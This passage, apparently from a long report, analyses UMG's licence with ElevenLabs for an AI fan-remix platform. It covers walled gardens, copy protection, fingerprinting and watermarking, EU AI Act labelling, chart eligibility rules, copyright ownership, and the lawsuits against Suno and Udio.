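Suno is a poor precedent for downloadable remixes of UMG's hits, however, because its users mostly make new songs and UMG does not license it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Suno's chief product officer, Brody, has said that ownership will work differently in its planned features built around particular artists because the results are "no longer original music creation". The same article says UMG has championed the walled garden model. The fan platform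 will therefore most likely resemble Udio or Spotify, at least at launch.

### Why UMG wants containment, and who objects

UMG's Michael Nash told Rolling Stone that the purpose of confining fans' versions to Udio is to avoid "direct cannibalization". If fans could put their versions on streaming services, those versions would compete with the artists' own tracks. He argued that versions kept on Udio should bring in entirely new revenue.

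A recent Australian hit gives his worry some support. A producer in Australia used AI-generated vocals and drums to make a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", which spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of the Australian singles chart for local releases and peaked at number two, according to Fortune (2026). Most AI music does far worse. Deezer receives tens of thousands of wholly AI-generated tracks each day, but they account for only 1% to 3% of its streams. A familiar song seems much more likely to find listeners than a new one by an unknown artist, so remixes of hits may be the AI music that labels have most reason to contain.

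Keeping fans' versions on the platform also makes it easier to honor promises to artists. If Hanne Lind withdraws "Slow Tram Home", a closed platform can remove every version of it and count how often people played each one, but it can't do either for files that fans have saved and passed on.

Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argued in February for "open studios, not walled gardens". People who make music usually want to do something with it, such as play it at a party, put it behind a holiday video or send it to a friend who doesn't subscribe. Nash has cited research by Pex, a company that tracks online content, which found that users had modified 30% to 40% of the music on social media, for example by speeding it up, slowing it down or remixing it. He took this as evidence that fans want to change songs, but it is equally good evidence that they want to post the results where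 their friends are, which they can't do in a walled garden. Some of them may prefer an unlicensed tool that lets them download a file.

### How Udio's users reacted

Udio disabled downloads without warning on 30 October 2025, the day after it announced the UMG deal, according to PPC Land. Users could no longer retrieve songs they had already made. Heise online's *AI Music* reported that one user on Reddit called this "a complete shift in how we use the platform", which many users had helped to build.

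Some Udio users announced plans to leave. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, offered free credits at an online meeting but did not promise to change the policy, according to The Decoder's *Udio’s copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates users*. Udio then reopened downloads for 48 hours from 3 November. Users kept their rights to the songs they saved during that period, including for commercial use, according to VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025).

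ElevenLabs could avoid much of this anger by announcing its rules before anyone pays. Udio's users had signed up for a service with downloads and lost that option overnight, and most of what they wanted to save was their own new music. A fan who remixes a UMG hit has a weaker claim to keep a copy. The complaints show how strongly some creators feel about keeping their work, but they come from people who chose to post and don't show how many customers a service would lose by never offering downloads.

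### How a platform enforces its walls

Hiding the download button stops only casual copying. To keep files on the platform, its operator can also add copy protection, which makes them hard to take away, and use fingerprints and watermarks to recognise any that are copied elsewhere.

Udio bought its copy protection from BuyDRM, whose service works with systems from Google, Apple and Microsoft, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Such systems generally encrypt the audio before sending it. When a subscriber presses play, a protected component in her browser or phone requests the key from a licence server. The server checks her account and sends the key in a form only that component can open, along with rules such as an expiry date. The component decrypts the music a little at a time as it plays, so the subscriber never receives an ordinary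 audio file.

But the fan has to be able to hear the music, and encryption cannot protect a sound once it is audible. Flaws in devices and leaked keys can also expose the files. Copy protection can make copying less common, but once one copy of a popular remix gets out, others can spread it. It also sometimes prevents a paying customer with an old phone from playing the music.

Fingerprinting, the second safeguard, identifies a recording by comparing a compact description of its sound with a database. The software measures the sound's energy at each frequency and moment, keeps the most prominent points, turns their pattern into short codes and stores them with the recording's name. When somebody uploads a track to a participating service, the service computes the track's codes and looks for a recording that shares many of them in the same order. If it finds one, it can block the upload, send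 it to a person for review or direct the track's earnings to the recording's owner.

*Universal Music Group and Udio Announce Udio's First Strategic Agreements* (Digital Media Net, 2025) lists fingerprinting and filtering among the changes to Udio's existing service. ElevenLabs, which already checks uploads to ElevenMusic, could also fingerprint each version as a fan makes it on the fan platform and share the fingerprints with streaming services. This would help because a remix may differ too much from the original to match the original's fingerprint.

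Engineers can make fingerprinting more tolerant of changes to a recording, but it then produces more false matches. Deezer reported in April that it was receiving about 75,000 AI tracks a day, 44% of its new music, which implies roughly 170,000 new tracks a day in total. If the software wrongly matched one in a thousand, it would flag about 170 tracks a day by mistake. Even a correct match only identifies the recording and doesn't show whether the uploader had permission to use it.

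A watermark is a faint signal that the platform adds to the audio. The software spreads a pattern across many moments and frequencies, quietly enough for the music to mask it. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the traces until they stand out from the music. The pattern can carry a number, and 32 binary digits are enough to give each of about 4.3 billion fan versions its own. If a remix left the platform, ElevenLabs could then use its number to find the account that made it.

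Heavy compression, background noise and further editing can weaken a watermark until the detector misses it. A stronger watermark survives more of this but is easier to hear. The detector can also make mistakes, which is serious if a platform closes accounts based on its results. And a watermark identifies only music from services that add one, so the lack of one doesn't show where a track came from.

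Suno has committed to both fingerprinting and watermarking, even though it allows downloads. Both methods are arguably more useful on an open service, where files are meant to leave the platform and the owners want to track them. But they work only if streaming and social media services check for them and act on what they find, which ElevenLabs and UMG can't make every website do.

### Who could own a fan's version

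American copyright protects only what people create. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that typing prompts does not, by itself, normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author. People can still own the words, melodies or performances they contribute, and sometimes their creative arrangement of generated material.

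The fan who wanted a dance remix of "Slow Tram Home" with two extra lines would therefore end up with a track whose parts have different owners:

| Part of the remix | Probable owner in the United States, before any terms of service |
|---|---|
| Lind's original vocal | Northgate, her label |
| The original tune and words | Joel Marsh and Petra Costa's publishers |
| Two new lines that the fan wrote | The fan, if they are original enough |
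| New drums generated from a prompt | Probably nobody |
| The synthetic vocal on the new lines | Probably nobody, though Lind may control the use of her voice |

The original owners also control adaptations. Under American law, a person who makes one with permission owns only what they added. Owning two lines of lyrics would not let the fan release the track, because it would still contain Northgate's recording and the publishers' song. Northgate would need the fan's permission to use the new lines, so it couldn't automatically release the track either.

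Platforms usually set out what users may do with their songs in the terms of service. Suno assigns to its paying subscribers whatever rights it has in the songs they generate, but it does not guarantee that any copyright exists in them. It also warns that rights holders may be entitled to revenue when users distribute songs elsewhere. In return, users give Suno a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use what they submit and generate, including to improve its models.

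UMG would probably want stricter terms for the fan platform. If a fan's new line caught on and Lind wanted to sing it on tour, neither she nor her label would want to negotiate with the fan first. The simplest solution would be for fans to give up their rights in what they add, or license them broadly to UMG and the artist, in return for personal permission to play and share the result on the platform. Many fans would accept this for a joke version of a chorus. Someone who had written a whole new verse might reasonably expect credit or a share of the money, but the companies have promised neither.

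### Labels that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act's rules for synthetic audio began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May, companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the technical marks that the Act requires. The fan platform had not launched by either date, so ElevenLabs will probably have to comply from the platform's first day in the EU, wherever the company is based.

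One of the two duties that matter most here falls on the company that provides an AI generator. It must mark the generator's output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that the audio is artificial. The marks must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible, and a watermark is an obvious way to make them. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies are exempt. That exception might cover adjusting a song's volume, but it is unlikely to cover adding a new chorus in a synthetic voice.

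The other duty concerns deepfakes, which the Act defines to include audio that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who uses an AI system to make one must disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently creative, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment, so a note beside the track would probably be enough. The duty doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which exempts most fans but perhaps not an influencer who earns money from remixes. It is less clear whether ElevenLabs itself would have to make this disclosure when a fan requests the imitation. It would be safest for the platform to label every such track automatically.

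A copyright licence doesn't discharge either labelling duty, because it is only the owner's promise not to object to a use. The labelling rules protect listeners, who are not parties to the licence, so UMG cannot waive them. Public authorities enforce the rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lind's consent doesn't remove the duties either, since an authorised imitation of her voice can mislead listeners as easily as an unauthorised one. A walled garden would make the marks easier to preserve, but the audio would still have to be marked.

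### Keeping AI tracks off the charts

The record industry has also proposed its own voluntary labels. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a capital "AI" would mean AI made all or most of a recording's creative elements, including the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. A lower-case "ai" would mark recordings made substantially by people with some help from AI. Artists, record companies and distributors would apply the labels themselves.

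On 29 July 2026, UMG, Sony Music, Warner Music Group and eight other companies, including BMG and HYBE, appealed to chart compilers to restrict AI recordings. They argued that many AI tracks come from tools trained on artists' music without permission and that such tracks are commonly associated with streaming fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. They did not ask for a complete ban. A recording would have to meet six criteria, which a licensed fan remix could easily fail:

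| Criterion | How a licensed fan remix might fare |
|---|---|
| The AI service is authorised and lawful | Should pass |
| The recording is substantially human-made | Depends on how much the software generated |
| There is no concern about manipulated plays | Depends on who, or what, plays it |
| It complies with copyright and personality rights | Should pass if everyone has agreed |
| Its release doesn't break the AI service's terms | Fails if the fan took it out of a walled garden |
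| Listeners are told about the use of AI where required | Depends on the distributor and streaming service |

The second criterion is the hardest to apply. According to Houghton's *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (2026), tracks tagged "AI-Generated" are automatically ineligible. A remix that keeps Lind's real vocal could still get that tag if the software generated all the main instruments. Voice conversion is harder to classify because a person sang the melody, but the software changed the voice.

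The first criterion also gives the labels some commercial leverage, since they grant many of the licences that make a service authorised. The criterion is hard to apply to Suno, for example, because Warner and BMG have licensed its new models while UMG and Sony are still suing over its earlier ones.

IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, adopted the principles the next day for the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It was working with its national groups to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including those in Germany, France and South Korea. IFPI (2026) did not list any chart in the United States, Britain or Japan. Australia applied its version from the chart dated 31 August (ARIA, 2026). The AI version of "Like a Prayer" appears to fail the Australian test, which requires a human to have performed the lead vocal.

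Spotify plans to count plays of AI remixes toward the original songs on its own charts. Thousands of remixes that cannot enter a chart themselves could therefore help push a human recording up the list. No decision has been announced on whether official charts will count those plays too.

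## How lawsuits over AI music bear on the licence

American courts are still deciding whether a company needs permission to train an AI model on recorded music. Universal Music Group (UMG) can charge AI companies anyway, partly because training is only one of the uses it licenses.

A fan platform needs licences for its output whatever the courts decide about training, because it delivers parts of actual hits to its customers. Doing this with whole catalogues would be very hard to defend without a licence. UMG can also supply things ElevenLabs could not get from a court ruling, such as original studio stems and introductions to artists.

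For training, a licence works more like insurance. American law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving a loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose a developer has copied 10,000 recordings, thinks it has a one-in-three chance of losing in court, and expects to pay $3,000 per recording if it loses. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it should be willing to pay about that much, plus its saved legal fees, to remove the risk.

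The $3,000 comes from a 2025 settlement in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). The settlement covers only past copying, whereas a licence usually covers future use as well.

### Fair use

Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, is more likely to qualify than copying that replaces the original.

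In its September answer to a lawsuit by UMG and Sony Music, Suno (2026) described its training as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that helps create a new, non-infringing product. This argument suits sound recordings particularly well, because American copyright law allows a new track to closely imitate an existing recording. The labels allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment, 2026) that Suno copied their recordings to make music that competes with them and could eventually drown them out.

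Two California judges ruled for AI developers in June 2025, in cases about books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, which led to the $1.5 billion settlement. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought large numbers of competing AI works could defeat a fair use defence in other cases.

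Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* cautions that this reasoning may not apply to music. Alsup found the training transformative partly because Claude's output did not resemble the authors' books, but people listen to Suno's songs for much the same reasons they listen to UMG's. Neither ruling binds the judges in the music cases.

### Can a licensing market count against Suno?

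The fourth fair-use factor gives UMG a reason besides the fees to sign licences. If AI companies routinely pay for music, the labels can argue that Suno's unlicensed copying costs them real income. Their complaint alleges harm to both existing and potential licensing markets.

A precedent dates from 1994, when a federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Publishers had set up a system to sell permission for such copies, and the court counted their lost fees as harm caused by the copying.

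One judge dissented because he found this circular. A publisher loses a fee only if it had a right to charge one, and it has that right only if the copying is not fair use. Counting the lost fee therefore means assuming the copying is not fair use, which is the question the court is supposed to decide. The majority tried to limit the problem by counting only traditional, reasonable or likely markets, but judges must still decide whether AI training is one of them.

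A working market has some value as evidence because it weakens the argument that nobody could obtain all the necessary permissions. But companies also buy licences because they fear being sued, so a market can develop for a right that doesn't exist. Both California judges refused to count lost training fees. The US Copyright Office took nearly the opposite view in May 2025, concluding that available licences should weigh against unlicensed training.

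UMG's publishing business has faced the same objection in a suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the judge denied the publishers an injunction because they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without one. She reasoned that they were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had settled whether training was fair use.

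The parties in the Suno case are now arguing over Suno's own deal with Warner Music Group. A magistrate judge ruled on 6 April 2026 that lawsuit settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on identifying markets for intellectual property, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* (2026). The labels objected that Warner's deal was a forward-looking commercial arrangement as well as a settlement.

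UMG's agreement with ElevenLabs may be more useful to the labels than agreements that settled lawsuits, since it apparently did not settle one. But if it covers only fans' remixes, Suno can reply that it is evidence of a market for remixes, not for training.

### UMG and Sony against Suno

The three major labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024, listing 560 recordings. Warner settled in November 2025, leaving UMG and Sony as plaintiffs. Suno admits that it built its models from tens of millions of recordings and that it took audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP, but it denies that this was unlawful.

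Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV issued two orders on 18 August 2026. The first, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), let the labels add a claim over the YouTube downloads. YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a code that changes periodically, known as a rolling cipher. American law forbids getting around a technical barrier that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Suno argues that anyone can listen on YouTube for free, so the cipher only prevents copying.

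Saylor compared the cipher to the encryption on DVDs. Anyone with a licensed player can watch an encrypted film, but courts have still treated the encryption as an access control because the player is the only authorised way to watch it. He did not decide whether Suno had broken the law, because the court first needs evidence of how YouTube's player and the downloading software work.

The labels may win this claim even if they lose on fair use, much as Anthropic had to pay for pirated books after winning on training. They are asking for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each recording counted as one act, the maximum would be $1.4 million for 560 recordings and about $150 million for 60,000.

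In the second order, Saylor refused to let the labels add to the case 61,026 recordings they had identified in Suno's training data by fingerprinting. Adding them would have raised the maximum copyright damages from $84 million to more than $9 billion. Saylor wrote that it would bring "complexity and delay" and that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He noted that the labels could bring a separate suit.

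Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September, listing 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels also allege Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music. If a court agreed, licences from some music companies would not have remedied Suno's earlier copying from others.

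Suno's defences in both suits include fair use and copyright misuse. Suno accuses the labels of using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. If Suno proved misuse, the labels could not enforce the copyrights concerned until it ended. Their licensing practices could therefore come under scrutiny too.

On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it had ruled on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The same day, Saylor set a new timetable for the first case:

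| Stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence on the YouTube claim | 20 November 2026 |
| First expert reports | 28 January 2027 |
| Motions that could decide the case without a trial | 22 June 2027 |

Those motions had been due in August 2026 under an earlier schedule, according to *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The deadline is now ten months later, and a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The losing side can then appeal.

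UMG and Sony currently challenge Suno's training but not the songs it generates. A proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice and other independent artists alleges that Suno's outputs also infringe copyright. Judge Saylor let that claim proceed in August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. The claim could eventually matter more to a remix service than UMG and Sony's case does.

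### Sony against Udio

Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal, according to *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026). In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York let Sony pursue a claim in its first suit that Udio had evaded YouTube's protections (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). On 29 June he refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 still in that case. Sony filed a second suit on 20 July over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. At the maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages could reach about $4.5 billion.

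Udio faces this claim despite having licences from both UMG and Warner. ElevenLabs' agreement with UMG likewise does not protect it from claims by Sony or Warner.

### GEMA against Suno

The German collecting society GEMA sued Suno in Munich in January 2025 over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. The case did not cover the sound recordings.

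GEMA gathered its evidence by prompting Suno with a song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style. It ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the closest matches, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court considered the prompts simple and open-ended because they left the music to Suno. The matches are good evidence that the model could reproduce the tunes, but they don't show how often ordinary users would get them, particularly since few people would type in an existing song's complete lyrics.

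According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), Suno argued that the works had no copyright protection and were not recognisable in the results. It said that its model held only general patterns and that GEMA's prompts had caused any resemblance. It also argued that American fair use covered the training, and that a German court had no power to decide that question.

The court held that Suno had infringed the songwriters' rights in several ways. It applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. It distinguished the California book cases because Suno's outputs were substantially similar to the original songs. It also found that the model contained copies of the works, stored on servers in Germany. The court compared this to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable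 for copyright* (2026). A German exception for data mining did not apply, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's protections to get the music.

The court held Suno, not the person typing the prompt, responsible for the outputs. By the same reasoning, ElevenLabs could be liable in Germany if its model inserted a recognisable melody from an unlicensed song into a fan's remix, even if the fan had not asked for it.

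The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works without permission, including for training in the United States, and to disclose the extent of its infringement. It also ordered Suno to pay damages but did not set the amount. The judgment was not final. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it disagreed with the judgment and was considering an appeal (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). No news of an appeal had emerged by early September.

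A higher court could well disagree. OpenAI has appealed against a similar judgment GEMA won in 2025, and England's High Court found no stored copies in a Stability AI image model. UMG's labels also can't simply repeat GEMA's case, because the rule that let the Munich court consider training in America applies only to collecting societies.

### Do lawsuits set the price?

The Next Web has argued that lawsuits set the price of AI music, which rights holders then collect through deals. This fits Udio, and it may also describe UMG's negotiations with Suno. Those talks had reportedly stalled over fees and equity by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026).

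The argument is weaker for ElevenLabs, which UMG is not reported to have sued. The cases against Suno and Udio may still have made a licence more attractive. But if ElevenLabs had trained its music models only on licensed recordings, UMG would have had little basis for a lawsuit, and the threat of one would have added little to the price.

GEMA, by contrast, named its price before it sued, and the lawsuit was a way to make a developer accept that price. It proposed its 30% licence rate in 2024 and sued Suno in January 2025. In July 2026, a week before the judgment, it launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files for AI developers.

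The courts have also given negotiators very little guidance on price so far. The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement are 200 times the ordinary minimum, and the Munich court has not yet set Suno's damages. Lawsuits probably most affect what a developer pays to settle claims about past training. The price of remixing famous songs should depend more on what fans will pay and on what UMG could earn by licensing the same songs to Spotify or Udio.

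### What each ruling could do to the value of a licence

| Outcome | Licence to train on UMG's music | Licence for fans' remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Suno wins on fair use and on YouTube | Loses much of its value in the United States | Changes little |
| Suno wins on fair use but loses on YouTube | Worth less, though developers still need lawful access to recordings | Changes little |
| UMG and Sony win on fair use | Worth much more | May rise if UMG sells both together |
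| Higher German courts uphold GEMA's victory | Worth more for compositions used in Germany | Worth slightly more, since the service is liable for what it generates |
| UMG and Sony settle with Suno | Depends on the settlement, with no ruling to guide others | Changes little |

Even if Suno won completely, UMG would still have something to sell developers for training. They might pay for clean, well-labelled recordings instead of collecting compressed copies from YouTube, and they would still face different laws in other countries. But UMG could no longer charge American developers for agreeing not to sue them, because it would probably lose such a suit.

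A victory for Suno could also hurt ElevenLabs, which might be paying for training rights that its competitors no longer needed. Its contract with UMG would determine whether it could then renegotiate. ElevenLabs's right to offer Lind's recording would still be valuable, because a ruling that Suno may train on her songs would not let Suno sell remixes of them.

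## ElevenLabs' place among licensed AI music companies

UMG has licensed several companies besides ElevenLabs to rework famous recordings, including one with hundreds of millions of listeners. ElevenLabs worked with independent music companies for a year before it reached an agreement with its first major label.

### From background music to hits

When ElevenLabs launched its first music product, Eleven Music, on 5 August 2025, it already had licensing deals with Landr, a music production and distribution service, and SourceAudio, which licenses music for uses such as films and advertisements, Billboard reported. At the launch, it announced two larger partners: Merlin, which represents 30,000 independent labels and distributors, and the publisher Kobalt.

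The model available that day did not yet use Merlin's or Kobalt's music. A source told Billboard that ElevenLabs would train a later version, Eleven Music Pro, on works whose owners had opted in. The first model presumably relied on smaller suppliers such as SourceAudio, so ElevenLabs could evidently sell a music generator without training it on well-known songs.

ElevenLabs' first music customers didn't need famous songs. A business that wants 40 seconds of cheerful guitar for an advertisement cares about the mood, the price and the risk of being sued, and a famous melody would only increase that risk. Independent catalogues suited this market. SourceAudio's includes production music, which composers write for film and advertising. One company often controls the copyrights in both the composition and the recording, so a developer can clear a track with a single signature.

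The major labels were also harder to approach at the time. All three were suing Suno and Udio, and none had settled. When Bloomberg asked whether ElevenLabs was negotiating with them, Staniszewski avoided the question but said he would "love to work with UMG, WMG, Sony".

ElevenLabs and Kobalt designed their licence for background music. According to an email to Kobalt's clients that Billboard obtained, the licence rules out "identifiable soundalikes" and any output that includes lyrics, song titles or artists' names. A fan platform needs nearly the opposite terms, because people who pay for a remix want to recognise the song. Those rules would have made it very hard to add UMG's hits to the same service, which may be one reason the new platform is separate.

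ElevenLabs later signed a deal with Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide, which gives no date. Billboard called the relaunch of ElevenMusic on 29 April 2026 a significant shift, since ElevenLabs now described the app as a "fan engagement layer" where people could remix songs by human artists. The app also carried two albums of AI-assisted music whose contributors included Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel.

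The relaunched app was in effect a small version of the platform ElevenLabs is now building with UMG, but with songs that few people knew. Well-known songs are the main thing a major label adds. UMG also has working relationships with the stars whose consent the platform needs, which would take a technology company years to build.

UMG's catalogue may matter less for the quality of ElevenLabs' models than for letting fans rework particular songs. Jack Brody of Suno told Music Business Worldwide that many improvements to music models come from research and tuning rather than data. He had a reason to play down the data, since Suno has no licence from UMG or Sony. Still, a model can learn how choruses work from thousands of obscure songs, while a fan who wants a salsa version of a particular hit won't accept a different song.

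### A first for ElevenLabs, not for the industry

In its announcement, Universal Music Group (UMG) called the agreement "ElevenLabs' first with a major label". ElevenLabs was at least the fourth AI music company to get a licence from a major label. UMG had licensed Udio more than ten months earlier, in October 2025. The following month, Warner licensed both Udio and Suno, and all three major labels licensed Klay.

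ElevenLabs had no publicly reported music licence from Sony or Warner by early December 2026. The missing Sony deal affects UMG's recordings as well as Sony's own artists, because songwriters signed to Sony's publishing business have shares in many songs that UMG's artists recorded.

### UMG's other AI partners

UMG has made agreements with AI and music technology companies for several different purposes:

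| Partner | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Klay | October 2024; licence in November 2025 | A listening service in which users can rework songs |
| Udio | October 2025 | A closed subscription service for making, customising and sharing music |
| Stability AI | October 2025 | Professional tools for artists, writers and producers |
| NVIDIA | January 2026 | Software that analyses recordings, for music discovery and artists' tools |
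| Spotify | May 2026 | A paid add-on for making covers and remixes |
| ElevenLabs | September 2026 | The fan platform, and audio products for artists and songwriters |
| Tyger | October 2026 | Music that players can add to video games |

Four of the seven partners, Klay, Udio, Spotify and ElevenLabs, are working on ways for fans to change existing songs. Stability AI overlaps with the other part of the ElevenLabs agreement, the joint development of tools for artists and songwriters. Music Business Worldwide reported that UMG recently joined Sony and Warner in investing in Stability AI. UMG has not announced an investment in ElevenLabs.

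ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) lists NVIDIA among UMG's licensing partners. NVIDIA makes the chips that developers use to train most AI models and is also an investor in ElevenLabs. Its work with UMG centres on Music Flamingo, a model that analyses a recording's harmony, structure and mood. The model could help listeners find songs, but it does not remix them.

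Tyger is only loosely an AI partner. Schwenger (2026), in *Universal Music schließt Lizenzvereinbarung mit Tyger*, calls it an adaptive music service for gamers but does not describe it generating music. Tyger will offer selected UMG recordings through a paid subscription and some of them through a free, ad-supported service. The platform was still in a test phase in October, with a catalogue of more than 400,000 songs, mostly by independent acts. The deal shows that UMG is looking for income from interactive music, but it does not let fans make their own versions of songs.

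### Why UMG licenses overlapping products

UMG already sells the same songs through Spotify, Apple, Amazon and many smaller services. A song isn't used up when one of them plays it, so another licence costs UMG little beyond the negotiation. An exclusive remix partner would have to pay enough to make up for the other fees UMG gave up, and nobody yet knows how much those fees would be.

Exclusivity would also give the partner more bargaining power. If one company controlled all licensed remixing of UMG's music and the business became popular, UMG would have nowhere else to send those fans when the contract came up for renewal. This is a particular concern with Spotify, because record companies already depend heavily on it for streaming income. A working ElevenLabs platform, even a much smaller one, would give UMG an alternative.

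The products will also reach people in different ways. Spotify, whose service covers 184 markets according to Music Business Worldwide, can offer a remix button to subscribers who have never thought of making music. Udio began as a song generator and attracts people who already enjoy making things with AI. ElevenLabs might appeal to fans who care most about voices. UMG can't tell in advance which of these groups will pay, so it makes sense to try several.

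If each of the four fan products had an independent one-in-four chance of becoming popular, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. These odds are invented, and the real figure is probably lower because all four could fail for the same reason. For example, most stars might refuse to take part, and a fifth licence wouldn't fix that.

UMG may also have an interest in the underlying technology. In August 2026, Music IP Holdings (2026) offered AI companies a licence to patents on AI music creation, and Udio and Grai were the first to adopt it. UMG published the announcement on its website, which is consistent with the earlier report of a patent portfolio linked to UMG. If ElevenLabs needs the same patents, it may have to pay for them as well as for the music. Neither UMG nor ElevenLabs has mentioned patents in relation to their deal.

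The overlap is less attractive for ElevenLabs than for UMG, because UMG can earn money whichever service a fan chooses, while ElevenLabs earns money only if the fan chooses its own. Few people are likely to pay for four remixing subscriptions. Artists may also tire of similar requests from several companies, although UMG could ask them about all its partners at once.

### Six companies compared

The table covers the companies whose licences or products are most similar to ElevenLabs'. The "Rights" column shows whether their known agreements cover recordings, compositions or both.

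| Company | Main music partners | Rights | Product | How the deals began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | UMG, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe, SourceAudio | Both from independents; UMG's compositions unconfirmed | ElevenMusic; separate fan platform for remixes, mashups and voices | Negotiation, with no reported lawsuit by a major label | ElevenMusic available; fan platform in development |
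| Udio | UMG, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt | Both | Closed service for making and reworking songs | UMG and Warner sued, then settled | Existing generator available; no confirmed launch of the new licensed service |
| Klay | UMG, Sony, Warner | Both | Listening service with songs that users can rework | Negotiation | No confirmed public launch |
| Spotify | UMG, Merlin, Kobalt, Believe | Both | Paid add-on for covers and remixes | Negotiation | Not launched; reportedly planned for early 2027 |
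| Stability AI | UMG, Warner | Not fully disclosed | Professional music tools | Partnerships, followed by investment from all three major labels | No confirmed release of the tools planned with UMG |
| Suno | Warner, BMG, Believe | Probably both, since Warner and BMG promise to pay songwriters | Generator of new songs; artist-based features planned | All three major labels sued; Warner settled | v6 models available; no confirmed launch of the artist features |

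ElevenLabs' catalogue does little to distinguish it from Spotify. UMG, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe have all licensed both companies, although for different uses. Spotify signed them one at a time between 21 May and 20 October 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide, and was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October. Believe has also licensed Suno, while Merlin and Kobalt have licensed Udio. Independent companies seem as willing as UMG to work with several competitors, so ElevenLabs will have to win customers with its product, its price or the artists who join.

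Klay has the most complete set of major-label licences, covering all three labels. It could in principle offer a mashup of a UMG singer with a Sony band, which ElevenLabs currently could not. But Klay still needs artists' consent and rights from outside publishers, and it gets far less public attention than Suno.

Udio already has a working music generator, which is separate from its planned joint platform with UMG. When Udio chose its copy protection in July 2026, its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, spoke of a "rapidly growing catalog of AI-generated music", according to Advanced Television. That catalogue comes from the existing generator. In September, ArtistDirect still described the joint platform as in development, although the companies had originally planned to launch it in 2026.

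By early December, none of the four fan products that UMG has licensed had a confirmed launch with UMG's hits. Spotify came closest. In February, its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, had told analysts that the technology was ready but a "rights framework" was missing. Nine months later, after four licensing deals, Spotify was waiting for artists.

### Suno's v6 models

Suno is the closest comparison to ElevenLabs because it also makes songs with AI and has recently moved to licensed music. On 9 September 2026, the day before the UMG announcement, it released v6 and v6-wild for paying subscribers and the smaller v6-mini for everyone. Suno developed the models with Warner, BMG and Believe. Brody said the company had trained v6 from scratch without using recordings from UMG or Sony.

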